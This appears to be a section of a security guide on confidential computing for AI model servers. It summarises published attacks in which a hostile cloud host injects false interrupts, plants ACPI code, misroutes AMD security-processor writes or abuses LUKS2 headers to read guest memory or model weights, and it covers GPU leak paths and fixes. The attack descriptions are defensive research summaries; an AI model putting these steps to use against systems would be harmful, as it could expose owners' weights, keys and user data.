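Each x86 interrupt has a number from 0 to 255, and the guest's operating system has a handler for most of them. Numbers 0 to 31 are for exceptions, which the processor normally raises because of something the running program did. Dividing by zero, for example, raises number 0. *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the hypervisor sends the guest a number it has no good reason to send.

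The main attack uses interrupt number 128, written 0x80 in hexadecimal. Old 32-bit Linux programs raise this interrupt to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The program first puts the number of the request in a register called eax. The kernel then carries out the request and puts the result in the same register. If the host injects 0x80 while a program is doing something else, the kernel treats whatever is in eax as a request and overwrites it with the result.

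This matters because functions also return their results in eax. When someone enters a wrong password in OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, the function that checks it returns 0. If the host injects 0x80 at that moment, the kernel looks up system call 0. An ordinary program is not allowed to make this call, so the kernel returns the error code −4. OpenSSH treats any value other than 0 as a correct password and lets the attacker in. A similar attack works on sudo, which gives ordinary users administrator rights. In both cases the guest runs only its own unmodified code, and the host never needs to decrypt the guest's memory.

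On AMD processors, the attack can also use other interrupt numbers. Number 0 normally indicates that a program has divided by zero. Linux responds by sending the program a signal, which some programs handle with their own code. One Java statistics library ignores new data if an arithmetic error occurs while it is updating an average. Schlüter and colleagues could make the library ignore every update by repeatedly injecting number 0. They also biased the training of a small neural network, but only after adding an error handler to its code themselves, so this is weak evidence of a threat to real training.

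Researchers compared platforms by injecting all 256 interrupt numbers into guests. SEV-SNP delivered every one, and 12 of them affected the running program. TDX dropped the numbers below 31, except for one urgent type of interrupt that it allows selectively. Of the rest, only 0x80 had a noticeable effect. In a similar test of Arm's equivalent technology, they found no handlers that an attacker could use.

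The host also has to inject the interrupt at the right moment. Before the attack, the researchers studied OpenSSH over 392 boots of an identical guest on an AMD EPYC 9124 to learn to recognise its pattern of page faults. During the attack they could narrow the target to about two pairs of pages, so a single injection worked 44.7 percent of the time. A wrong guess either does nothing or crashes OpenSSH, which then restarts, and the host can try again. The attack on sudo always worked, but it requires an ordinary user account in the guest.

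The attacks on TDX also always worked, but under easier conditions. Schlüter and colleagues had limited access to a TDX machine, so they added a loop to the target programs that waited for the interrupt. These attacks show that TDX delivers interrupt 0x80 and that the guest mishandles it, but not that an attacker could time the injection against an unmodified program. TDXdown later provided a way to follow a TDX guest instruction by instruction.

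A model server doesn't need to accept remote logins, and removing OpenSSH blocks the exact attack that the researchers used. The host could still change the result of any other function that returns 0 to refuse something.

### Fixes for Heckler

On TDX, the hypervisor can inject 0x80 only through the guest's virtual APIC, which records external interrupts. Linux now checks that record and rejects an external 0x80. In the researchers' version, the check took 14 lines of code and added 460 processor cycles to a genuine system call.

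The same check isn't enough on AMD, where the hypervisor can also inject an interrupt by writing its number into a control structure that the processor reads when the guest resumes. The kernel can't reliably check whether the program's last instruction was a system call either, because x86 instructions vary in length and the kernel can't always tell where the last one began. Linux therefore turns off support for 32-bit programs by default in SEV guests, which removes the handler. Before this change, every guest image that Schlüter and colleagues surveyed had the support built in, including those that Google Cloud and Azure recommended for confidential VMs.

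Neither change stops the host from injecting a false arithmetic error on AMD. To detect one, the kernel would have to repeat the program's calculation and check whether it failed. This part of the problem was still unfixed in March 2024. The researchers recommended that AMD filter interrupts in the processor, as Intel does.

### WeSee: a request for help that the guest never made

Soon afterwards, the same group found a more powerful attack on AMD processors. It uses exception 29 (#VC), which AMD added for confidential VMs. Some instructions, such as those that identify the processor or access an emulated device, only work with the hypervisor's help. On an ordinary VM, the hypervisor reads the values it needs from the guest's registers. It can't do this on a confidential VM, so the processor raises #VC and the guest's own handler takes over. The handler reads a code giving the reason for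 the exception, copies only the values the hypervisor needs into a shared page, waits for the answer, and copies it back into the guest.

In *WESEE*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) found that the hypervisor could inject #VC itself and choose the reason code. The Linux handler, which is meant to limit what the host sees, didn't properly check whether the guest had executed an instruction that needed the hypervisor's help. It would therefore carry out operations the guest had never requested. If the reason code indicated a write to a device, the handler copied data from the guest into the shared page. If it indicated a read, the handler copied data supplied by the hypervisor into the guest.

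A single false exception can expose or change one register. To reach the kernel's memory, the researchers injected more false exceptions while the handler was still running. These changed the address the handler was about to use and made the handler skip the checks that would have stopped the attack. The host could then read or write eight bytes at any address in the kernel's memory. Linux places its kernel at a random address to make such attacks harder, but the researchers found the address from page faults and one leaked register.

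Each read or write took 34 false exceptions, and the attack managed about nine reads or nine writes a second. Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated three uses on an EPYC 9124 running Linux 6.5 with AMD's recommended settings:

| Goal | Reads and writes | False exceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the keys of an encrypted web connection from the kernel | 8 reads | 288 | 6.0 seconds |
| Disable the guest's firewall | 4 reads, 5 writes | 238 | About 2.6 seconds |
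| Open a command line with administrator rights | 4 reads, 52 writes | 2,891 | About 11 seconds |

They confirmed that the stolen keys decrypted traffic they had recorded. For the other two, they first changed the memory permissions that forbid writing new code into the kernel, then wrote the code. Unlike the TDX version of Heckler, these attacks needed no help from the target program. The attacks did depend on which functions shared a page of memory, so an attacker might have to find new targets for a different kernel version.

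TDX has a similar exception, number 20, and the researchers found that Linux's handler for it also lacked the check. But TDX doesn't let the hypervisor inject that exception, and the trusted TDX module supplies the details of the request, so they concluded that WeSee doesn't work on TDX.

### What this means for a model server

WeSee gives the host the same access to a model server as to any other SEV-SNP guest, although Schlüter and colleagues didn't test the attack on a model server. The host can read anything that the guest's kernel can, including prompts, keys, and any weights in the processor's memory.

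Copying 140 gigabytes of weights through the false exceptions would take roughly 60 years, because nine reads a second yield only about 74 bytes. An attacker has two faster options. One is to read a 32-byte data key, which takes four reads, or less than half a second once the attacker knows where it is. The host can then decrypt its own copy of the weight file. The other is to open a command line as administrator, which takes about 11 seconds, and copy files at the machine's normal speed.

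A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this, because an attacker with administrator rights inside the guest can read the weights before the driver encrypts them for the GPU. Attestation doesn't reveal the intrusion either, because the launch digest describes the software the guest started with, and the attack happens later.

### The Linux fix for WeSee

AMD responded by changing the Linux kernel so that the handler checks whether the guest's current instruction could have caused the exception, and stops the guest if it couldn't. This prevents the host from running its own code in the guest, but Schlüter and colleagues found that the handler still leaks eight bytes because it copies a register to the shared page before making the check. The host can read the value even though the guest then shuts down. A host could in principle restart the guest and repeat the attack, which matters for a secret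 that stays the same between launches, such as the data key for the weights.

Four other open-source guest projects with their own #VC handlers differed in how vulnerable they were. Enarx was safe because its handler already checked the instruction against the one type it supported. Project Oak, which is mainly used with Google's hypervisor, had no such check, and its developers added one after the researchers reported this. In COCONUT-SVSM, which runs at the most privileged level inside a guest, the researchers could still corrupt a program's registers by substituting one valid type of request for another. Mushroom was safe as long as the guest used a hardware mode called Alternate Injection.

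The Linux fixes have an advantage over microcode updates because they are part of the guest. The model owner chooses the kernel, and the launch digest covers it, so the host can't substitute an older version without detection. An owner who starts from a cloud provider's standard image still has to confirm that its kernel includes the fixes.

### AMD's hardware defences

AMD offers or has announced three features that change how the host delivers interrupts. The table gives their status in March and April 2024, when the two papers appeared.

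| Feature | How an interrupt reaches the guest | What can reject a false one | Status in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Injection | The host can inject only number 28, and the guest then reads the real number from a shared queue | The guest's handler for number 28 | Present in the processors, but mainline Linux lacked support |
| Alternate Injection | A trusted layer inside the guest receives the host's interrupts and passes them on | The trusted layer | Present in the processors, but mainline Linux lacked support |
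| Secure AVIC | The guest tells the processor which numbers the host may send | The processor | Announced in November 2023, with little documentation |

Restricted Injection alone doesn't stop Heckler. The host can still put vector 0x80 in the queue, and the guest will run its handler unless a check prevents it. AMD's supporting software had no such check when Schlüter and colleagues examined it. Alternate Injection has the same limitation, since its value depends on which interrupts the trusted layer blocks.

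There were also practical obstacles. Linux developers rejected an early set of patches from Microsoft because a second interrupt might corrupt the kernel's memory if it arrived while the guest was still handling the first. Using both modes together requires a small hypervisor inside the guest, and in earlier work that design cut the throughput of databases and web servers by 57 to 85 percent.

Secure AVIC looks better suited to the problem because the processor does the filtering. Schlüter and colleagues call it a good candidate in Heckler, but say in WeSee that it is unclear whether it would stop false #VC exceptions. They would prefer AMD to block these in microcode, since a hypervisor never has a valid reason to inject one. AMD treated WeSee as a software bug and said it was working on a combination of Restricted and Alternate Injection. Intel's exception filter suggests that blocking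 false exceptions in the platform is feasible.

TDX's filter is on by default, as are the Linux changes in kernels that include them. But a cloud provider can leave AMD's modes off even when the processor supports them. Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon all offered SEV-SNP when Schlüter and colleagues published WeSee, two months after warning cloud providers. The researchers couldn't tell from the system files whether Windows guests on Azure used either mode. A model owner using an AMD guest in 2026 therefore needs to ask the provider which mode is active and what it filters, and to make sure the host can't turn it off while the guest is running.

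## What happens when the guest believes what the host tells it about devices?

ÆPIC Leak exposed data from a protected environment to the host. Data sent from the host to the guest can be just as dangerous, because the guest depends on the host for its disk, its network card and the description of its hardware. If the guest acts on a false value without checking it, its own software may corrupt or expose its memory.

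### How a guest reads an emulated register

Most of a virtual machine's devices are programs on the host. A driver, the part of the kernel that operates a device, reads a device register through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO) with an ordinary load instruction. If the device is emulated, there is nothing at that address, so the load fails and the processor exits to the hypervisor. The hypervisor identifies the register the driver was reading, supplies a value and lets the guest continue.

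On a confidential VM, a driver's request to read from a device goes through the guest's own exception handler, which on AMD is the #VC handler that WeSee abused. The handler sends the hypervisor the address and size of the read and passes the returned value to the driver. It can't check that value because it has no information about which values make sense for the device.

Developers usually wrote drivers for hardware they trusted. Suppose a network card has eight queues and a register that holds the number of the next queue to serve. A working card returns a number from 0 to 7, so the driver might use it as an array index without checking it. A hostile host can return 5,000 instead, which makes the driver read or write far outside the array. A skilled attacker may be able to use this to take control of the guest kernel.

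The host can also change a value in shared memory after the guest has checked it. For example, a driver may check a length in a shared buffer and then read it again when it copies the data.

On an ordinary server, these bugs gave the hypervisor no new access, because it could already read and write all of the guest's memory. Developers therefore had little reason to look for them.

### What Linux asks of drivers

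Linux developers traditionally defended the kernel against hostile programs on the same machine and attacks through a few outside routes, such as networks, USB and Thunderbolt. For confidential VMs, the Linux kernel documentation adds the goals of keeping the guest's private memory and registers confidential and intact, and of preventing the host from gaining the guest kernel's privileges.

The documentation also distinguishes malformed input from malicious input. The queue number 5,000 is malformed, and a driver can reject it with a range check. Malicious input, such as a false time or predictable random numbers, has a valid form, but the host has chosen it to do harm. A range check can't catch this, so the guest needs a source that the host doesn't control.

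The documentation's list of threats does not include defences. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, their audit of WhatsApp's AI service for the security company Trail of Bits.

One defense is to find the drivers that take input from the host and remove those the guest doesn't need. The analysis tool smatch can find where drivers in the kernel's source code read values from the host, and trace those values through the code. On Meta's guest kernel, it flagged the driver for a type of PCIe switch that the service had no obvious need for. A hostile host could have made the guest run this driver by pretending to plug in such a switch. Hess and colleagues recommended disabling the driver. The tool shows where host data enters the code, but someone still has to determine whether the code handles it safely.

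The other defence is a list of permitted devices. Intel's developers wrote a filter for TDX guests that checks each new device against such a list before the kernel uses it. The permitted drivers are mostly for virtio devices, a standard family of virtual disks, network cards and similar hardware. Intel's script for sorting smatch's results leaves these drivers out because the guest can't work without them. A hostile host can always reach these drivers, so they need the most careful review.

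### Firmware tables that contain code

At boot, an x86 operating system gets much of its information about hardware from ACPI tables supplied by the firmware. The tables describe devices and contain small programs in a bytecode called AML. The kernel runs these programs to handle details that vary between machines, such as how to start a device. They run with the kernel's privileges and can read and write physical memory.

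In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables. QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, passes them to the guest's firmware, which passes them to the kernel. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* describes this process. The page is a copy of a security advisory for Contrast, software for running containers in confidential VMs.

In finding TOB-WAPI-17, Hess and colleagues showed that the host could use the tables to run code in WhatsApp's guests. They gave a guest an extra table that described a fake device. During boot, the guest's kernel ran the device's start-up routine, which wrote a marker value to a memory address the auditors had chosen, and they later found the marker there. They rated the finding high severity because a Meta engineer with control of a host could have used the same method to read and change a guest's memory.

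Attestation didn't reveal the extra table because the launch digest covers the guest's initial memory, and the firmware fetches the ACPI tables later through a virtual device. A guest with a malicious table therefore had the same digest as an unmodified one, and WhatsApp users' phones would have accepted it.

The attack's discoverers presented it publicly in 2024, before the audit began in February 2025. *BadAML* (Takekoshi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious cloud provider could use it to run any code in a guest. Like WeSee, this would let the host take the data key for a model's weights, or any weights in the guest's memory. But the problem is in a firmware interface that nearly all x86 machines use, so Takekoshi and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the operating system and hardware.

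Meta fixed the problem with a new bootloader, based on the Stage0 firmware from Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected digest of the table, and the bootloader compares that expected digest with the digest of the table QEMU supplies. If the host changes the table, the comparison fails. If the host changes the expected digest, the launch digest changes too, and the user's phone can reject the guest.

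A match shows that the table is the one Meta chose, but someone still has to check that it is harmless. Meta keeps the table and the QEMU command that generates it, and Hess and colleagues recommended publishing both.

Takekoshi and colleagues propose an AML Sandbox, which restricts the AML programs in the tables to unencrypted memory. In their tests, legitimate AML never needed anything else. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7 percent longer on Linux and 75.8 percent longer on Windows, but there are few such accesses and most happen at boot. This approach suits a guest that has to run on many kinds of host, because its owner doesn't need to know every valid table in advance. In *ACPI*, Privasys (2026) proposed a similar restriction for the Linux kernel.

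### Misrouting the security processor's writes

The host can also mislead the hardware that is meant to protect the guest. In AMD's server processors, an internal network called the Data Fabric carries each memory request to either the memory chips or a device, using separate routing rules for memory and MMIO. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the MMIO rules so that some of the security processor's writes never reached memory.

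Those writes set up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and who may write to it. The table is in ordinary memory, and some of its entries protect the table itself. Before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor can write to this memory freely. The security processor is then supposed to replace whatever is there with safe entries.

At boot, the security processor sets the memory routing rules and then starts a main core, which runs the motherboard's firmware (the UEFI or BIOS). This firmware sets the MMIO rules and asks the security processor to lock them. But AMD's threat model treats the firmware as untrusted, because a cloud provider can control it. Schlüter and colleagues modified the firmware so that it sent neither the lock request nor a later message that the boot was complete. The security processor didn't check whether the lock was on, so the hypervisor could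 still change the MMIO rules once the operating system was running.

The attacker then added an MMIO rule that sent requests for the Reverse Map Table's addresses to a place where no device responded. The fabric ignores MMIO rules when a main core requests memory, but it applies them first to the security processor's requests, even when they are writes to memory. The security processor's writes to the table were therefore lost, and SEV-SNP started with a table that the hypervisor had prepared and that allowed the hypervisor to keep editing it. The ownership checks still ran, but they relied on entries that the attacker controlled.

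The researchers used this access in two attacks. The first turned on debug mode, in which the host can ask the security processor to decrypt a guest's memory. An attestation report shows whether debug mode is on, so they changed the setting after the guest had passed attestation. The setting is in an encrypted page, so they couldn't directly write the value they wanted. But each time they overwrote the encrypted block, they had a 50 percent chance of turning debug mode on, and the guest couldn't detect failed attempts. In 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

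The second attack forged attestation. The security processor keeps a guest's launch digest in the same encrypted page. The researchers copied the encrypted digest of an honest guest into the page of a guest running different software. Each time, the security processor then signed a report containing the honest guest's digest.

A model owner's key server would accept the forged report and send the data key to the attacker's software. With debug mode, the host could instead wait until the real guest had received the key and then read it from the guest's memory.

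The attacker has to install modified motherboard firmware. Some manufacturers block firmware they haven't signed, which could stop an intruder who controls only the host's operating system but offers little protection against a cloud provider that designs its own motherboards. Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and had no suitable motherboard for older generations. They couldn't test Intel's TDX either, because Intel doesn't document the relevant routing and checks.

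AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (14 April 2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and attributes it to a missing check of the lock. The description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the bulletin also lists firmware fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which use older designs. Owners of those processors should install the update too. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025.

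AMD rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10, counting a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, even though debug mode lets the host decrypt the guest's memory. As with ÆPIC Leak, a model owner should treat the flaw as more serious than its score suggests.

The bulletin also gives the minimum firmware version that an attestation report should show for each series. The key server has to enforce this minimum, because the host decides whether to install the update. The forgery the researchers demonstrated changed the launch digest but not the firmware version, so checking the version is still useful against it.

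Schlüter and colleagues warn that locking the rules isn't enough, because malicious firmware could add the overlapping rule before the lock. The security processor also needs to check for overlaps after locking. A more complete fix would make the fabric route the security processor's memory requests by the memory rules, as it does for the main cores. They couldn't determine whether that would require new hardware.

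In *BREAKFAST*, a related attack, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) redirected the security processor's writes to internal control registers instead of discarding them. They confirmed this on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. AMD gave the flaws separate CVE numbers, so an owner shouldn't assume that the fix for CVE-2025-54510 covers them. The server maker Supermicro describes another flaw, in which the hypervisor changes a system setting and the security processor may then read outdated data from memory. In all of these cases, the security processor relied on a configuration that untrusted software could change.

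### A disk header that turns encryption off

A guest that needs to keep data between restarts has to store it on a disk the host controls. Linux guests commonly encrypt such disks with LUKS2, a format designed to protect PC and server disks from thieves. Unlike a thief, who usually has one copy of the disk and can't return it to its owner with changes, a hostile host can change the disk at any time, even while the guest is running.

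A LUKS2 disk starts with a header. The header contains the volume key, which encrypts the data, in a "keyslot" that a passphrase unlocks. It also specifies a cipher for the keyslot and a cipher for the data. One option is a null cipher, which ignores the key and returns the data unchanged.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes two ways to exploit this trust. In one, the host gives the guest a disk with the null cipher in the keyslot. Any passphrase then opens the disk, so the host doesn't need to know anything about the guest's keys. In the other, the host changes only the cipher for the data. The guest's real passphrase still works, and no error appears. In both cases, the guest then writes its secrets to the disk in plaintext. The host can also plant files that the guest will read as its own.

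Trail of Bits found the problem in eight confidential computing systems and knew of no real attacks that used it. Seven of the projects had released fixes by 30 October 2025, when the company published its findings. The eighth, Confidential Containers, said that the affected code wasn't in production use. *CVE-2025-58356*, a vulnerability notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity of the flaw in Constellation, one of the eight systems, as 8.3 out of 10.

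The developers of cryptsetup, the Linux tool that opens these disks, responded that LUKS isn't designed to detect tampering in this setting and that they need the null cipher for compatibility with older disks. Version 2.8.1 rejects a null cipher in the keyslot when the passphrase isn't empty, but it still accepts one for the data. To exploit the null cipher for the data, the host needs a header from a disk formatted with the guest's passphrase, and it can copy one from the guest's existing disk.

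The effect on model weights depends on how the guest uses the disk. If the owner encrypts the weight file separately and the guest decrypts it only in private memory, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the disk holds only ciphertext, and turning off LUKS reveals nothing more. But if the guest saves a decrypted copy to speed up the next start, the host gets the whole model at the speed of the disk. If the guest saves the data key there, the host can decrypt its own copy of the weight file.

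In the null-cipher attack, data that the guest encrypted earlier stays encrypted, and would look like random bytes if the guest read it through the null cipher. Trail of Bits' statement that an attacker can extract all confidential data stored on the disk is therefore too broad for this attack. Other header flaws could still put existing data at risk. An earlier one, CVE-2021-4122, let an attacker decrypt a whole disk by abusing an automatic recovery process.

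Trail of Bits recommends three ways to check the header:

- The guest can store an authentication code for the whole header, computed with a secret key, and check it before opening the disk. Trail of Bits prefers this method because it detects any change. Two of the seven projects chose it.
- The guest can read the header's settings and accept only safe ones. The other five projects did this, which keeps existing disks usable.
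- The guest can include the settings in its attestation, so that the key server decides which ones to allow.

As with any file from the host, the guest must copy the header into private memory, then check that copy and use it to open the disk.

A host can have the key to a guest's disk even when the disk's header has safe settings. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes a host that encrypts a disk itself, keeps the volume key, and seals a copy to the guest's virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that stores a computer's keys. Both the guest and the host can then open the disk. Checking the cipher names won't reveal this, because the disk really is encrypted. The guest needs evidence of where the key was created, such as a signature from the trusted environment that made it.

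The default LUKS2 settings also don't detect changes to the data itself, so the host can corrupt the disk or restore old encrypted blocks without the guest being alerted. Cryptsetup has an experimental option that adds an authentication tag to each sector, but the host can restore the old tags along with the old data. Red Hat concludes that Linux has no good defence against this at present. The problem is easier to solve for weights than for a database, because the weight file doesn't change while the model is in use. The guest can copy the file into private memory and check it against a known digest, which catches both corruption and old versions.

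### Measure it, validate it or remove it

In all three cases, trusted software used an input that nobody had measured or checked. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports the same mistake in a file of environment variables, which a host could have used to load its own code. It concludes that a TEE should treat any data outside the measured boot process as potentially hostile.

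Measurement works for inputs that are fixed before the guest starts, such as the kernel or the ACPI tables, as long as the key server knows the correct values. Measurement at launch can't cover a device register that changes thousands of times a second, or a disk that the guest writes to.

The guest has to validate those inputs as they arrive, for example by checking that a number is in range or comparing a file with a digest. A check against a list of safe settings is only as reliable as the list, and Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* warns that attackers may still find other ways to alter a LUKS header after the fix in cryptsetup.

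Removing an input avoids these problems, but the guest loses any function that depends on it. A model server can do without many such functions because it does one job on known hardware. Its owner can leave out most device drivers, keep decrypted weights off the disk, and block AML programs from accessing private memory. The server still needs a network connection and a GPU, so their drivers have to withstand hostile input.

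None of these measures helps if the security processor signs false reports. On AMD machines, the key server should therefore check the firmware version before it relies on the launch digest.

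## What can the host see and change between the processor and the GPU?

The host can see when the guest calls on the GPU, and it can read and change some of the bookkeeping around the encrypted messages. These findings come mainly from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. The paper reports no way for the host to read weights or prompts in plaintext.

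NVIDIA publishes the source code for only one part of the system, the driver modules that run in the guest's kernel. The researchers added logging to those modules and replaced the encryption library used by the closed part of the driver with a version that recorded each call. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They couldn't inspect the GPU's firmware, so parts of their account are guesses, which they label as such.

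### The protected region of GPU memory

GPU-CC reserves most of the GPU's memory, for example 90 percent, as the Compute Protected Region, which holds the weights, prompts and intermediate results.

On an ordinary server, the host reaches a GPU through windows called BARs in the physical address space. BAR0 gives access to the control registers, and another window gives access to the GPU's memory. The host can still use both after assigning the GPU to a guest. With GPU-CC on, a firewall in the GPU blocks access to the protected region of that memory through the memory window.

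The GPU also has to stop its own programs from copying protected data to unprotected memory. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the GPU blocks that engine's access to any other memory and raises a fault on any attempt. NVIDIA engineers writing in ACM Queue describe a similar, older feature for films, which keeps decoded video frames in a protected area. No engine that reads those frames can write outside that area, except the one that drives the display.

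Four components of the GPU handle the traffic with the guest:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the next component.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and answers calls from the guest's driver.
- SEC2, a security processor, checks signed commands and clears memory. It can decrypt data but can't encrypt it.
- The copy engines move data in bulk, encrypting it as it leaves the protected region and decrypting it as it enters.

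### Forty-four session keys

The guest's driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret when the GPU starts. They use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, and a key exchange that stays secure even if the host reads every message. They then derive 44 keys from the secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each copy engine has four keys: one per direction for the kernel and one per direction for ordinary programs.

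The host could also record an encrypted message and send it again later. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains the defence. The sender combines the key with a counter that changes for every message. The receiver keeps its own count and ignores any counter value that arrives with the message, so an old message fails the authentication check.

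The guest checks the GPU's signed report using a chain of five certificates, three of which the driver supplies. The guest's verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. It then checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.

The report includes the GPU's security settings, which a model owner should also check. NVIDIA's development mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on, which can reveal what a program is doing.

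### What the register scan found

The firewall can't block all host access to BAR0, because the host needs some of its registers to manage the GPU. For example, Asad and Grunseid turned GPU-CC on and off through a BAR0 register. The host can't use this register to quietly remove the protection from a running guest, because a new setting takes effect only after the GPU resets, and a reset destroys the session keys.

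To find out what else the host could read, Gu and colleagues scanned BAR0 on two H100s, one with GPU-CC on and one with it off. Their program read all 16 MB of BAR0 4 bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per GPU.

| Result of the read | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

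The unprotected GPU returned about 333,000 values, some 320 times as many as the protected one, so the firewall hides a great deal. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the researchers' conference slides (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), goes too far in saying that it hides 99.78 percent of the control registers. Most addresses in the window returned errors even without GPU-CC, so many of them probably had no readable register to hide.

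An address that reads as zero may be empty, may be blocked by the firewall, or may hold a register that really contains zero, so a zero doesn't show whether a register exists there or what it does. With GPU-CC off, many unusable addresses return error codes. Turning it on replaces nearly all of those errors with zeros, so an attacker can't tell an empty address from a blocked one.

A register that reads as zero may still be unsafe, because some registers accept commands but return nothing useful when software reads them. The researchers' scan only read registers, so it couldn't show whether the host can change anything by writing to them.

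The 1,042 fields that still return values are also hard to judge, because NVIDIA doesn't publish specifications for its control registers. Many could hold harmless data, such as the GPU's model number or temperature. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what each field does and why the host needs it. Outsiders could learn more by repeating the scan while the GPU runs different AI models. A field whose value changes with the model or the prompt would deserve a closer look.

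### The six data paths

Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic that cross between the guest and the GPU through staging buffers.

| Data path | What is encrypted | What the host can read | What the host can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GSP | The contents of calls and replies | Message headers, queue pointers and a table of addresses | The pointers that select the next message |
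| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | The headers of the calls that request the transfers, and the time each one takes | The same queue pointers |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | The details of each fault | A pointer that moves when the GPU adds a report | No confirmed route |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU memory | Routine commands and their completion signals | The commands that set up the system through SEC2, with their queue and completion signals | The set-up queue's pointers and completion signals, but not the signed commands |
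| Commands to clear memory | Nothing, but the driver signs the commands | The commands and their authentication tags | Completion signals, but not the signed commands |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Bulk data, and probably program code | Unknown | Unknown |

### Call headers and queue pointers

The clearest leak is in the calls to the GSP. The driver encrypts the contents of each call but leaves the header in plaintext. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by reading the shared memory from the hypervisor.

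The driver and the GSP find their messages through a table of 129 memory addresses. The first entry is the table's own address, so the host can recognise the table when searching memory. The table leads to the two queues, and the queue pointers show which messages are current. Each message header contains a sequence number and the number of queue slots that the message fills. When a message fills more than one slot, the researchers say, the slot count identifies the type of call with high accuracy.

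The value of this information depends on what the driver uses the calls for. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay on every GPU operation and attribute it to this call path, which would mean the host could count every operation. But Gu and colleagues found that the steps for launching a program on the GPU stay almost entirely within NVIDIA's closed user-level driver, which doesn't communicate with the GSP. Their evidence is more direct because they logged the calls. If they are right, the host can learn mostly about set-up and management from the headers, and much less about each step of a model's work.

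The host can also change the queue pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GSP skip calls, repeat them or take them in the wrong order, but they don't demonstrate an attack. If the calls use message counters as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a repeated or misplaced call should fail its authentication check. Changing the pointers would then let the host stop the GPU, which it can do anyway, but not make it compute something wrong.

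Encrypting the headers and pointers, as the researchers recommend, would keep the host from seeing which call is being made, but the host could still tell that a call took place because it would see the shared memory change.

### Timing of memory transfers

The driver also uses the GSP to move small pieces of data in and out of the protected region. Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers during the life of one guest. The 453 reads and 3,941 writes each moved between 8 and 4,096 bytes.

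Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the call's fixed overhead took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell a large transfer from a small one, but probably couldn't tell 8 bytes from 256.

The researchers recorded these times in the guest's driver. A host would have to infer them from changes in the shared queue, probably with less precision. The experiment confirms that time depends on size, but not that a host can learn a secret from it. The transfers carry GPU management data, whereas weights and prompts most likely travel through the copy engines. Gu and colleagues suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays.

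### Completion signals that the host can forge

The GPU signals to the driver that it has finished a task by updating a memory location called a semaphore. SEC2 can't encrypt, and none of the 44 keys protects data that SEC2 sends back to the driver, so its semaphores are in plaintext and the host can change them.

To clear a large block of memory, the driver divides it into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command for each. SEC2 updates a semaphore after every chunk, and again when the whole block is clear. If the host forged the final update, the driver might treat the block as clear while it still held old data.

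Even then, the host wouldn't gain access to the old data, because the firewall would still protect it. The GPU is also supposed to delete its keys and wipe its memory before the host can see that memory again. The data would be more likely to leak to another program in the same guest that received the uncleared memory. This risk is small for a model server that runs one program for one owner, and greater for a guest that serves several customers.

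Older versions of the driver signed the clearing commands with a key that they also used for other work. Newer versions reserve two keys for clearing, one for signing and one for encryption, but don't yet use the encryption key. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA may plan to use it to hide the commands. That wouldn't protect the semaphores, because the key is only for data going to SEC2.

### Lower risks

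Unified virtual memory uses SEC2 only during setup. The driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to create 16 channels for launching work and 16 for confirming it. The queues for these channels are inside the protected region, and the driver encrypts the commands it later sends through them.

The set-up commands are in plaintext, but they are predefined and contain no secrets, so reading them reveals little. The host could change the queue pointers to direct SEC2 to false commands, but SEC2 would reject any without a valid signature. In an earlier version of their paper, Gu and colleagues counted this as denial of service, which GPU-CC doesn't try to prevent. The later version describes it as a partial threat to the integrity of execution and recommends encryption. Neither version describes a way to run a false command.

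The researchers also rate the leak from memory faults as low risk. The GPU encrypts its fault reports but exposes their position in the queue through a BAR0 register, so the host can count them. Faults are rare in most programs. The count could reveal more about a program that uses unified virtual memory to run a model too large for the GPU. Such a program may fault more often, because the system moves pages in response to faults.

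### The unknown path

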